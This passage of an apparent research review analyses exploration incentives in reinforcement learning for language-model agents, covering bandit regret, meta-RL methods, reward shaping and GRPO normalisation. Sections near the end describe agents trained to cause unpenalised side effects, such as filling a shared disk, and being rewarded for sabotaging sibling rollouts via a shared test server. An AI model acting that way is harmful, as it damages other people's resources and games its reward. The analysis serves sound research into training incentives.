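Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with medicines and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, every participant is a patient, so each wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing face creams measures skin moisture before it sells any, so it needs to pick the best cream, and the bad ones it tested hardly matter.

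They then prove that the two aims conflict. Suppose a strategy guarantees an expected cumulative regret of at most a constant times ε(n) on every bandit with yes-or-no payouts. For any three or more arms with different success rates, all below 1, there is some ordering of the arms for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that does not depend on n. A smaller ε means a higher floor under the simple regret, whatever rule the agent uses to recommend an arm. The best possible rate for cumulative regret is ε(n) = ln n, and simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of n. If the agent pulls all arms equally often, simple regret falls exponentially. The proof uses the case where the best arm happens to start with a run of failures, because an agent that avoids poor arms will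 then rarely return to it.

In a rough calculation, an agent has 1,000 pulls on two arms, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 50%. At the end, it picks the arm with the higher average. If it splits the pulls equally, its cumulative regret is 50, and it picks the worse arm about 0.07% of the time. If it pulls the worse arm only 50 times, its cumulative regret is 5, but it picks the worse arm about 8% of the time.

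The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but Bubeck and colleagues show, in theory and in simulations, that strategies built for low cumulative regret can have lower simple regret than equal sampling when n is small or moderate. A language-model agent usually has time for a few dozen experiments at most, so the conflict between the two goals may be mild within a single rollout. The resources each experiment uses probably matter more.

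### The price of a test

In the two-arm example, one arm pays a known q, and the other has probability p of paying 1 on every pull and otherwise always pays 0. If only the last pull counts and at least two remain, the agent can test the unknown arm and then use the better arm for the last pull. It earns 1 with probability p and q otherwise, an expected gain of p(1−q) over always pulling the known arm. This gain is positive whenever p is above 0 and q is below 1.

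If each test costs c, testing is worthwhile when

$$p\,(1-q) > c$$

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.04, p must exceed 0.08, whether two pulls remain or a hundred. When every pull is rewarded, the threshold falls from 0.33 with two pulls left to 0.01 with a hundred. An agent with a terminal reward therefore needs to know what a test costs, but it needs to know how long it can use the result only if its reward is cumulative.

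Because testing doesn't reduce the reward, the agent also has no incentive to test early. Its expected reward is the same whether it tests on the first pull or the second-to-last, and whether it tests once or fifty times.

### Agents that learned not to explore

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, cover both kinds of scoring with one formula:

$$J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau_K) + G(\tau_{K+1}) + \dots + G(\tau_{H-1})\,\right]$$

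The expectation is an average over tasks and trials. A trial has H episodes, numbered from 0, and G(τ_k) is the discounted return within episode k. K, called the *shot*, is the index of the first episode that counts. RL² has K = 0. A larger K lets the agent explore in early episodes whose returns don't count, and a rollout with a terminal reward resembles the extreme case in which only the last episode counts. The background section of *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that both versions are still in use.

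*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduces E-RL², a version of RL² that sets the rewards of exploratory episodes to zero when computing the weight update. The network still receives those rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them within the trial. Training used three exploratory episodes per trial.

The main test was Krazy World, a grid with eight kinds of tile, including goals worth +1, tiles that kill the agent, and locks that need a key. The colours and the effects of the controls can change from task to task, so the agent has to learn what each colour and control does. E-RL² reached the highest final score. RL² did comparatively poorly, and Stadie and colleagues saw it find one goal and then stop exploring. In a separate set of mazes, E-RL² solved many and RL² only a few. The comparison somewhat favours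 E-RL², because only the fourth and fifth episodes were scored, and RL² had also been trained to earn reward in the first three.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, avoided that problem by measuring total reward over all episodes, which is what RL² is trained to maximise. They argue that training on cumulative reward can lead an agent to avoid exploration even when exploration would raise its total. In the two-arm example, let p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, with 20 undiscounted pulls. Testing gives up 0.4 reward on average, and an agent that always uses what it learned gains an average of 0.95 over the remaining 19 pulls. But early in training, an agent does not reliably return to a good arm after finding it. If it returns less than 42% of the time, testing lowers its total reward, so training makes tests rarer and the agent has fewer chances to learn to return. If only the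 last pull counted, using the result poorly would reduce the gain from a test but could not turn it into a loss.

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, meaning to earn as much reward as possible from what the agent already knows. The two policies share all but the last layer of a network. Training reinforces an exploratory episode if the exploiting policy then beats its best score so far, regardless of what the exploratory episode earned. After training, Norman and Clune choose the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward.

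| Environment | Does exploring cost reward at first? | First-Explore | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-arm bandit, one arm always pays 0.5 | Yes | 127.7 | 56.1 |
| Ten-arm bandit, one arm always pays 0 | No | 128.4 | 117.9 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | No | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Ray maze | Yes | 0.47 | 0 |

The bandit task lasted 100 pulls, and the other nine arms gave an average reward of 0 across tasks. Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. In the treasure rooms, the agent moves blindly around a 9 × 9 grid for ten episodes. Objects are worth between −4 and 2, with an average of −1. One in three is worth revisiting, and those have an average value of 1, so trying a new object is worthwhile only if the agent can return to it more than three times. RL² learned to stay almost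 still. In the maze, each of three goals has a 30% chance of giving a reward of +1 and otherwise gives −1. Perfect play would earn 0.64, but RL² learned to spin on the spot, which earns exactly 0. VariBAD and HyperX, two later methods that also train on cumulative reward, did about as badly in the treasure rooms and the maze.

The timing of reward does not explain the whole gap between First-Explore and RL², because First-Explore also has a different architecture and update rule, and it scores higher even where exploring sacrifices no reward. The change in RL²'s own score is better evidence that timing matters. Raising the safe arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 leaves at least as much reward available in every bandit, but RL²'s score fell by more than half. The earlier bandit results of Duan and colleagues do not contradict this, because the arms in those bandits all looked alike at the start and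 the agent gave up nothing by trying a new one.

### When free exploration still goes unused

When exploring no longer reduces the agent's reward, the agent loses a reason to avoid it but still needs a reason to do it. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the agent can't learn that information is useful until it knows how to use it, and can't learn how to use it until it gathers it.

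In the simplest example, the agent takes one unscored exploratory action and then one scored action. Only one of the eight exploratory actions reveals which task the agent faces, and in each task one scored action gives a reward of 1. At first the agent gets little reward even after the revealing action, because it has not learned how to use that information. It therefore rates the revealing action no higher than the others, and may rate it lower. If it picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the highest-rated action, it may take the revealing action only once in 80 episodes.

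Liu and colleagues' alternative, DREAM, learns exploration and exploitation separately. During training, it gives the exploiting policy a compressed code for the task, so that policy can learn without any exploration. It rewards the exploring policy at each step for observations that make the code easier to predict. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a general version of the simple example, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the exploratory episode.

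E-RL² was also tested in a grid where coloured buses lead to different places in each task. The agent had one unscored episode to ride the buses, or in another version to read a map, and then one scored episode. After a million training steps, E-RL² earned no more than an agent that cannot explore, so leaving the first episode unscored was not enough to teach it to explore. DREAM explored optimally in the same test, but it needs a label that identifies each training task, which Norman and Clune argue makes it hard to apply when every task is new.

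A language model probably has an easier start because it can already read an error message and use it to change a program before any reinforcement learning. Useful information therefore already raises its success rate. The problem should return when the model cannot yet act on what it finds, because a thorough investigation and a careless one then both fail and earn 0.

### Costs that the verifier does not check

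A terminal reward does not penalize exploration, though exploration may still use resources or cause harm, depending on the task. Suppose two agents fix the same bug and pass the same tests. The first makes five tool calls. The second makes 500, fills a shared disk and emails three strangers for help. With a reward of 1 for passing and no other penalties, both earn 1, so the reward does not favor the first. Delay, spending and annoyance to other people also leave the reward unchanged unless they affect the tests.

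Bubeck and colleagues' distinction between testing medicines and testing cosmetics applies here. A coding agent in a disposable sandbox is like the cosmetics company, because it can break things and start again. An agent with access to a live customer database is more like a doctor running a trial. If developers train an agent in the sandbox and deploy it on the database, it will have learned to explore under conditions that no longer hold.

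Norman and Clune warn that their exploring policy does not avoid negative rewards, so a robot chef trying a new recipe could damage the kitchen or endanger people even if its reward function penalised both. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the exploring policy. Beck and colleagues also note that a free exploration period allows more risk-taking, though the drawback they mention is wasted training.

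A terminal reward does count damage that lowers the chance of final success. Suppose a test in the two-arm example has probability d of breaking the machine, leaving a final reward of 0. Testing is then worthwhile when

$$(1-d)\,\bigl(q + p(1-q)\bigr) > q$$

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, p has to exceed 0.11, so a sensible agent becomes careful. The same rule gives the agent no reason to be careful if the test breaks somebody else's machine.

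A turn budget also discourages exploration, but very unevenly. If an agent has 50 turns and needs 20 to write and check its fix, it can investigate for 30 turns without losing any reward, but one more turn loses it the whole reward. In practice the agent does not know exactly how long the fix will take, so each turn of investigation adds to the risk of running out of turns. This added risk is close to zero early in the rollout and can rise steeply near the limit.

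### Step costs and potential-based shaping

Developers can add intermediate rewards to penalize effort or to make learning easier, but either use can change which policy is best. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and earns extra reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal is risky, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the balancing reward forever. Similarly, a bonus for getting the ball can give a robot footballer an incentive to neglect scoring.

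Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. It starts with a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that can represent, for example, how close the agent is to its goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential Φ is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy starting from the same state gets the same total, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. At γ = 1, the shaping reward around any loop adds up to zero, because the agent ends at the same potential it started with.

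Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, but it can make learning slower as well as faster, according to a textbook from the University of Queensland.

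A fixed penalty per step does not fit the potential-based shaping formula. At γ = 1, a potential that falls by c with every step would produce a penalty of c per step, but the potential must return to zero at the end, so the last step would add back all the penalties. Without that final correction, the penalty reduces the total reward of long rollouts more than that of short ones, so it can change which policy is best.

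In the RL² maze, the penalty for 25 steps cancels the reward for a success. An agent that could stop at any time in such a maze would do best to abandon a search with a 50% chance of success if it expected the search to take more than 12.5 steps. With only a terminal reward, it would keep looking. A step penalty is still the right choice if extra steps really are that undesirable, but the developer has to set its size correctly, and potential-based shaping cannot express such a penalty.

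### Rewarding progress in reasoning

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that outcome rewards waste computation when a model reasons at length. Because every part of a successful rollout gets the same credit, the model uses more tokens than it needs on easy problems and can run out of tokens on hard ones before it finds the answer. The paper therefore treats a long solution as a meta-RL trial whose episodes are successive stretches of reasoning, and aims for low cumulative regret.

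As evidence, they studied a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on competition mathematics. They split its reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", cut it off after different numbers of segments, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on in solutions with 6 to 10 segments, but it stopped rising and sometimes fell in solutions with 41 to 45. On these long solutions, stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers did better than continuing to reason.

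This is weaker evidence against outcome rewards than it looks. The model learned by imitating R1's solutions, so outcome rewards shaped it only indirectly. Long solutions also tend to come from problems that are hard for the model, where slow progress is expected. The majority vote is stronger evidence because it shows that the partial reasoning already contained information the model failed to use.

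Their remedy, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress to the outcome reward. Let J be the probability of a correct answer if the model has to stop and answer now. A segment z that follows the text c earns

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z; c) = J(\text{after } c \text{ and } z) - J(\text{after } c)$$

Qu and colleagues place their bonus for each segment between RL², which rewards every episode, and E-RL², which ignores the reward from exploration. A segment with a wrong answer can still earn the bonus if it makes a correct answer more likely.

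The bonus has nearly the form of a potential-based reward at γ = 1, with J as the potential, so its total over a solution cannot favour early progress. Suppose J starts at 0.2 and is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after three segments. The bonuses are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. A solution that reaches 0.9 in its first segment and then makes no more progress also gets 0.7, although its cumulative regret is lower. The bonus can discourage segments that make no progress only if training credits each segment with its own share of the total. Qu and colleagues' objective does this by scoring each segment on its own progress from a fixed starting text. But a segment then gets no bonus for progress it makes possible later, as if the discount factor between segments were 0, and only the outcome reward still covers the whole solution.

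They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | DeepScaleR 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward and progress bonus (MRT) | 55.9% | 47.1% |
| Outcome reward and length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |

MRT's gain is two to three times that of GRPO, as Qu and colleagues report, but this amounts to about one percentage point. The token savings are more substantial, with MRT using 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than outcome-reward training to reach the same accuracy. MRT also samples more during training, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total computation, so extra training data could explain some of the difference. The poor result for the length penalty depends on the size of the penalty,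 since the discounted GRPO runs described earlier shortened responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

The analysis by Qu and colleagues also points to a simpler remedy, which is a tight token limit during training. DeepScaleR's developers first trained it on outcome rewards with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000. Qu and colleagues found that the model had lower regret at nearly every budget after the 8,000-token stage than after the later one. During the first stage, its responses became shorter while its accuracy rose. A tight limit discourages wasted tokens even when only the final answer earns reward.

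## What comparing rollouts of the same task does to the objective

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of its group, the set of rollouts of the same task. Some versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the objective unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. When the rewards in a group are almost the same, the division can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized update.

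### Subtracting the group mean

A baseline leaves the average direction of an update alone as long as it does not depend on the action. The group mean seems to break this condition, because it includes the reward of the rollout under evaluation. An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), avoids the problem by using b_i, the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write out how the two baselines are related, with μ as the group mean:

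$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\bigl(R_i - b_i\bigr)$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 with the group mean as the baseline and 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 with the leave-one-out mean. Each failure gets −0.25 and −0.286, respectively. Using the group mean shrinks every advantage by a factor of 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

The mean-only update therefore follows the gradient of the average success rate, which is the objective that an undiscounted 0/1 reward defines. A small exception is that when group sizes differ, prompts with larger groups get more weight, because the factor that scales each prompt's gradient is 3/4 for groups of four and 63/64 for groups of 64.

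The subtraction also removes anything that adds the same amount to every sibling's total. Potential-based shaping does this at γ = 1, because its total depends only on the starting state, which all siblings share. Such shaping therefore has no effect if each rollout gets a single total reward.

### What the division optimises

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is small when nearly all of a group's rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it enlarges the update. They called this a question-level difficulty bias. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), only subtracts the mean.

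Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, worked out which objective the division produces. Suppose the model solves a task with probability p and the reward is 0 or 1. In a large group, the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1−p)). The mean-only update follows the gradient of p, so after the division it follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

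Over many tasks, GRPO with division by the standard deviation raises the average of 2·arcsin√p, where p is the success rate on a task, instead of the average of p. A gain in success rate has a weight of 2 when the model solves the task half the time, and 4.6 when it solves it 5% or 95% of the time. Going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 50% to 54%.

The result assumes that the model is updated once per batch of rollouts, and it leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reached the same formula in the same month. They also derived the exact objective for any group size.

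The average of p is not obviously the better goal. Bay and Yearick point out that the extra weight can help with hard prompts, where the mean-only update is very small. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to the plain success rate. They compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better option varies by task. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making updates noisier.

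Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter. But besides removing the division by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO stops dividing each rollout's loss by its length, which had weakened the penalty on every token of a long wrong answer. The shorter answers probably come from this second change, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation either.

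### Small groups

Developers often use groups of 8 or 16, where the arcsine formula is only approximate. Bay and Yearick derived an exact expression for the update from one group. If k of G rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of (G−k)/(Gσ) and each failure has one of −k/(Gσ), where σ is the group's standard deviation. Adding these up over the group gives

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

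The terms in brackets are the average directions in weight space that make the successful and the failed rollouts more likely. The update adds the first and subtracts the second, scaled by σ if the recipe divides by the standard deviation and by σ² if it doesn't. For a group of eight with one success, the scaling factor is therefore 66% of an evenly split group's with the division, and 44% without it.

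A small group limits how much extra weight a task can get, because the smallest standard deviation a mixed group can have is √(G−1)/G. The table gives the weight on a gain in success rate, computed with Davis and Recht's exact formula.

| Success rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% or 80% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
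| 1% or 99% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.1 |

Only differences within a column matter, since the learning rate can absorb a factor common to the whole column. In a group of two, the only mixed result is one success and one failure, so the standard deviation is always 0.5 and dividing by it changes only the step size. A task with a 5% success rate has 1.3 times the weight of a task with a 50% success rate in groups of eight, and 2.3 times the weight in very large groups.

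Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that lists how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved each one in 64 attempts. They called a problem extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, the division raises extreme problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

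In that run, Bay and Yearick trained 6,000 toy policies rather than a language model. Each policy had a single parameter that set its success rate on one prompt. Over 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may come from larger steps, because dividing by a number no greater than 0.5 at least doubles every update. The run confirms the formulas, but it cannot show what happens when tasks compete, because no two policies share a parameter.

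### Silent groups

With 0/1 rewards, a group is silent if all its rollouts succeed or all fail. For a task with success rate p, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight rollouts, the probability that all receive the same reward, making every advantage zero, is under 1% when the success rate p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math this would happen in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. When they sampled groups of eight from the recorded attempts instead, the figure was 43%. For 11.2% of the problems, the model's recorded attempts either all failed or all succeeded, so larger groups would have made no difference.

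When the standard deviation is zero, GRPO's formula gives 0/0, so software either adds a small constant to the divisor or skips the group. The reference penalty can still change the weights. In one of the runs by Fatemi and colleagues, GRPO trained on problems the model could not solve. Reward and policy loss stayed at zero, and the penalty alone made the model's shortest responses collapse. If an agent that has to explore fails in every rollout of a group, the rewards don't change the weights, even if some of its investigations were careful and others careless.

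*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In a series of runs that added one change at a time, this step was added last and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The share of prompts with only correct answers grew throughout training, so without filtering, each batch would have given the model less and less to learn from.

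*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more rollouts for hard prompts. The surviving groups do come mainly from medium-difficulty problems, but unfiltered GRPO also learns nothing from the groups the filter discards. If replacements come from the same pool of prompts, the filter leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and only restores its size. Redrawing the same prompt until its group is mixed would change that direction. In groups of eight, a task with a 5% success rate would then have 3.9 times the weight of a task with a 50% success rate, three times its relative weight in ordinary GRPO.

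### A reweighted prior over hidden tasks

The difficulty bias has a further consequence for an in-context learner, which often cannot identify its task at first. None of these papers derives this consequence, although Davis and Recht's general formula comes close, so the argument here is an unpublished derivation.

Suppose a test fails for one of several hidden reasons, and the opening of the rollout looks the same in each case. Let w_z be the probability of task z, and p_z the model's success rate on it. All siblings in a group share the same hidden task, as they do when each starts from a copy of the same broken code. With large groups and the division, training comes to rest when

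$$\sum_z \frac{w_z}{\sqrt{p_z(1-p_z)}}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_z = 0$$

An agent trained on the plain average success rate reaches a stationary point when Σ w_z ∇p_z = 0. The two conditions match if we replace w_z here with a weight proportional to w_z/√(p_z(1−p_z)). At a stationary point, an agent trained with group-relative advantages therefore acts as if tasks it almost always or almost never solves were more common than they are.

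For example, suppose cause A is responsible for 60% of failures and cause B for 40%. The agent has time to pursue only one cause, and it fixes the bug 40% of the time if it picks the right one. Always pursuing A maximises average success, at 24%. With the division and very large groups, training instead settles on pursuing A about 74% of the time. The agent then fixes 30% of the A bugs and 10% of the B bugs, or 22% overall. Because success is rarer on the B bugs, the division gives them enough extra weight to offset their lower frequency, so training weights A and B as if they were equally likely.

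The extra weight is too small to cause this hedging in groups of eight, where the agent would always pursue A, but it would be large enough in groups of 16. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, so the effect could occur at group sizes that developers use.

The arcsine objective can also reverse the ranking of two strategies. In the table, two causes are equally likely, and the agent can either assume cause A or spend part of its budget on a diagnosis that helps equally with both.

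| Strategy | Success on A | Success on B | Average success | Average of 2·arcsin√p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bugs, assume A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Hard bugs, diagnose | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Easy bugs, assume A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 2.31 |
| Easy bugs, diagnose | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.21 |

On the hard bugs, the policy of assuming A has a higher average success rate than diagnosing, but diagnosing scores higher under the arcsine objective. On the easy bugs, diagnosing has the higher average, but assuming A scores higher under the objective. These reversals happen because the curve 2·arcsin√p is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1. At low success rates, losing the last few points on B lowers the objective more than gaining the same number of points on A raises it. At high success rates, bringing A close to certainty raises the objective more than the points lost on B lower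 it. Both reversals also occur in groups of eight, though the margin for the hard bugs falls from 11% to 2%.

The same curvature limits what the reweighted prior can predict. When success rates are below 50%, a balanced resting point like the one in the 60/40 example is stable. Above 50%, it can be unstable, and training will then move away from it towards one task. The reweighted prior describes any point where training has stopped, but its weights depend on the success rates at that point, so it can't predict where training will stop.

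The effect disappears if one policy can master every task. Davis and Recht note that any increasing transformation of the success rate has its maximum where all success rates are 1. An agent with enough turns to find the cause and fix it does not need to trade one task against another. The trade-off appears when a turn limit, an irreversible first step or a lack of skill rules out doing well on both. The effect also disappears if the recipe only subtracts the mean, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and the agentic stage of GLM-5 do.

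Rollouts in the same group may also face different hidden tasks, for instance if a simulated user has a new secret preference in each one. The group's success rate p is then an average over the hidden tasks, and GRPO applies the arcsine to that average. Since the arcsine always increases with p, a strategy with an average success of 0.21 scores higher than one with 0.20, and training weighs the hidden tasks by their true frequencies. The bias remains only between prompts. The drawback is more noise, because a rollout can get a positive advantage just by drawing an easy task.

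### How small differences in reward become large

Dividing by the standard deviation has a much stronger effect once rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the normalised advantages. DAPO's correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, therefore gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. In a group of two, the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between their rewards.

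This matters for a discounted terminal reward. Suppose every rollout in a group succeeds and a rollout of L tokens earns γ^L. For γ close to 1,

$$r_i = \gamma^{L_i} \approx 1-(1-\gamma)L_i, \qquad \hat{A}_i \approx -\frac{L_i-\mathrm{mean}(L)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − γ. Rollouts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have a mean length of 250 and a standard deviation of 112, so their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. These advantages are almost the same at γ = 0.9999 and γ = 0.999999. They shrink only when the differences in reward become as small as the constant the software adds to the divisor. *APR* (2026), a paper on removing redundant reasoning, shows the same cancellation for a penalty proportional to length. Extending that result to a discount is a derivation of the same kind as the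 reweighted prior.

Without the division, the four advantages at γ = 0.9999 would be about +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, and a weaker discount would shrink them further.

When a group contains both successes and failures, the discount has the small effect it was meant to have. For example, suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, one in 900 tokens and the other in 9,000, and γ is 0.999999. The short success gets an advantage of +1.74 and the long one +1.72. If all eight succeed, the same discount determines the whole update. A model that solves a task 98% of the time gets all eight answers right in 85% of groups, and from those groups it learns only to write shorter answers.

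How strongly GRPO favours speed therefore depends on how often the model succeeds at a task, and much less on γ. Ayoub and colleagues proved that success outweighs length when γ is close enough to 1, but their guarantee applies to the discounted return and does not carry over to GRPO's update. If shorter rollouts are slightly less reliable, training could settle below the best achievable success rate, because most groups would contain no failures to offset the preference for shorter rollouts.

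An agent that reads the tests carefully before editing the code may use 400 tokens where the other three rollouts in its group use 100, 200 and 300. If all four pass, the careful rollout gets an advantage of −1.3, about the same as a failed rollout gets when five of eight succeed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups where 15 of 16 answers are correct. Because the advantages must sum to zero, correct answers of above-average length can get negative ones. The paper proposes a length penalty small enough that a correct answer of average length usually keeps an advantage of at least zero. Making the penalty smaller does not help when every answer in the group is correct.

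Two simple ways to avoid the problem are to leave out the division or to use DAPO's filter, which, as *APR* notes, discards groups in which every answer is correct. The filter has to count correct answers. A filter that discarded groups with equal rewards would keep these groups, because the discount makes their rewards unequal.

Other fractional rewards can cause the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied a recommender system that could score a suggestion by the share of people who had named it. If only one list in a group contained a match, it got the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a length limit, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplification of small rewards as a worst case. For 0/1 rewards in groups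 of eight, it finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation differs from dividing by a constant by at most a factor of 1.51.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reach a related conclusion about the penalty that keeps a model near its reference version. If a developer subtracts this penalty from the reward before normalisation, the division rescales it differently for every prompt, so they apply it after computing the advantages. The same reasoning applies to penalties for tool calls, spending or side effects. If a developer applies such a penalty before the division, it has little influence while an agent often fails and becomes much stronger once the agent nearly always succeeds.

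### When siblings affect one another

Sibling rollouts do not compete with each other, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero, as long as each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout. An agent then cannot change its siblings' scores, so it cannot gain by making them fail. The leave-one-out identity shows this by writing the advantage as the rollout's own reward minus a number that the rollout cannot influence. The siblings' scores measure how hard the task is.

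Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied what happens when one rollout can affect another's reward. Let own(y) be the reward that a rollout y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that its G − 1 siblings can expect given y. They proved that the mean-only update trains the model, on average, as if the value of y were

$$\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)$$

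When rollouts are scored independently, ext(y) is the same for every rollout and drops out. If one rollout's score can depend on another's, an update that raised the group's total reward would give ext(y) a weight of +1. GRPO gives it a negative weight, so it rewards an agent for lowering its siblings' scores.

Suppose that, once all eight rollouts have finished, their tests run on one shared server. An agent that leaves a heavy process running reduces each sibling's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The seven siblings together lose 0.7 successes on average, and GRPO credits the agent with 0.7/7 = 0.1. Training therefore reinforces leaving the process running, unless doing so lowers the agent's own chance of passing by more than 10 points. This example applies the theorem to a case that Gao and colleagues did not test. The theorem assumes that the model generates the rollouts independently.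 If agents could see each other's changes while they worked, the theorem would not apply directly, though the incentive to interfere would probably remain.

Gao and colleagues ran experiments on rewards that already depend on the group by design, such as bonuses for answers that differ from one another. In a group of two rollouts, the bonus raises both rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. With eight rollouts, 3/7 of its proper weight remains, and no group size preserves more than half.

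In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so that its answers over many samples would match the country's real distribution. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. GRPO with two samples per question raised the error to 0.49, because the model learned to give the majority answer almost every time. With eight samples, the error was 0.18. The paper's own method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with what it adds to the group's total reward. Its error was 0.08 with either two or eight samples.

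On open-ended prompts with a reward for both quality and variety, two-sample GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.3 to 2.7, while Team-GRPO gave 4.6. The GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples when asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50.

A developer may not want to maximise the group's total reward. Gao and colleagues argue that a developer might want to count a rollout's effect on its siblings fully or ignore it, but would hardly want to reward the rollout for making them worse. Larger groups bring the weight GRPO gives this effect closer to zero, but never make GRPO count it in the right direction. Their tests used short answers and open-ended text, not agents with tools. Developers of such agents can prevent interference between siblings by giving each rollout its own sandbox and scoring it separately, but a sandbox does not help if the reward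 itself compares siblings.

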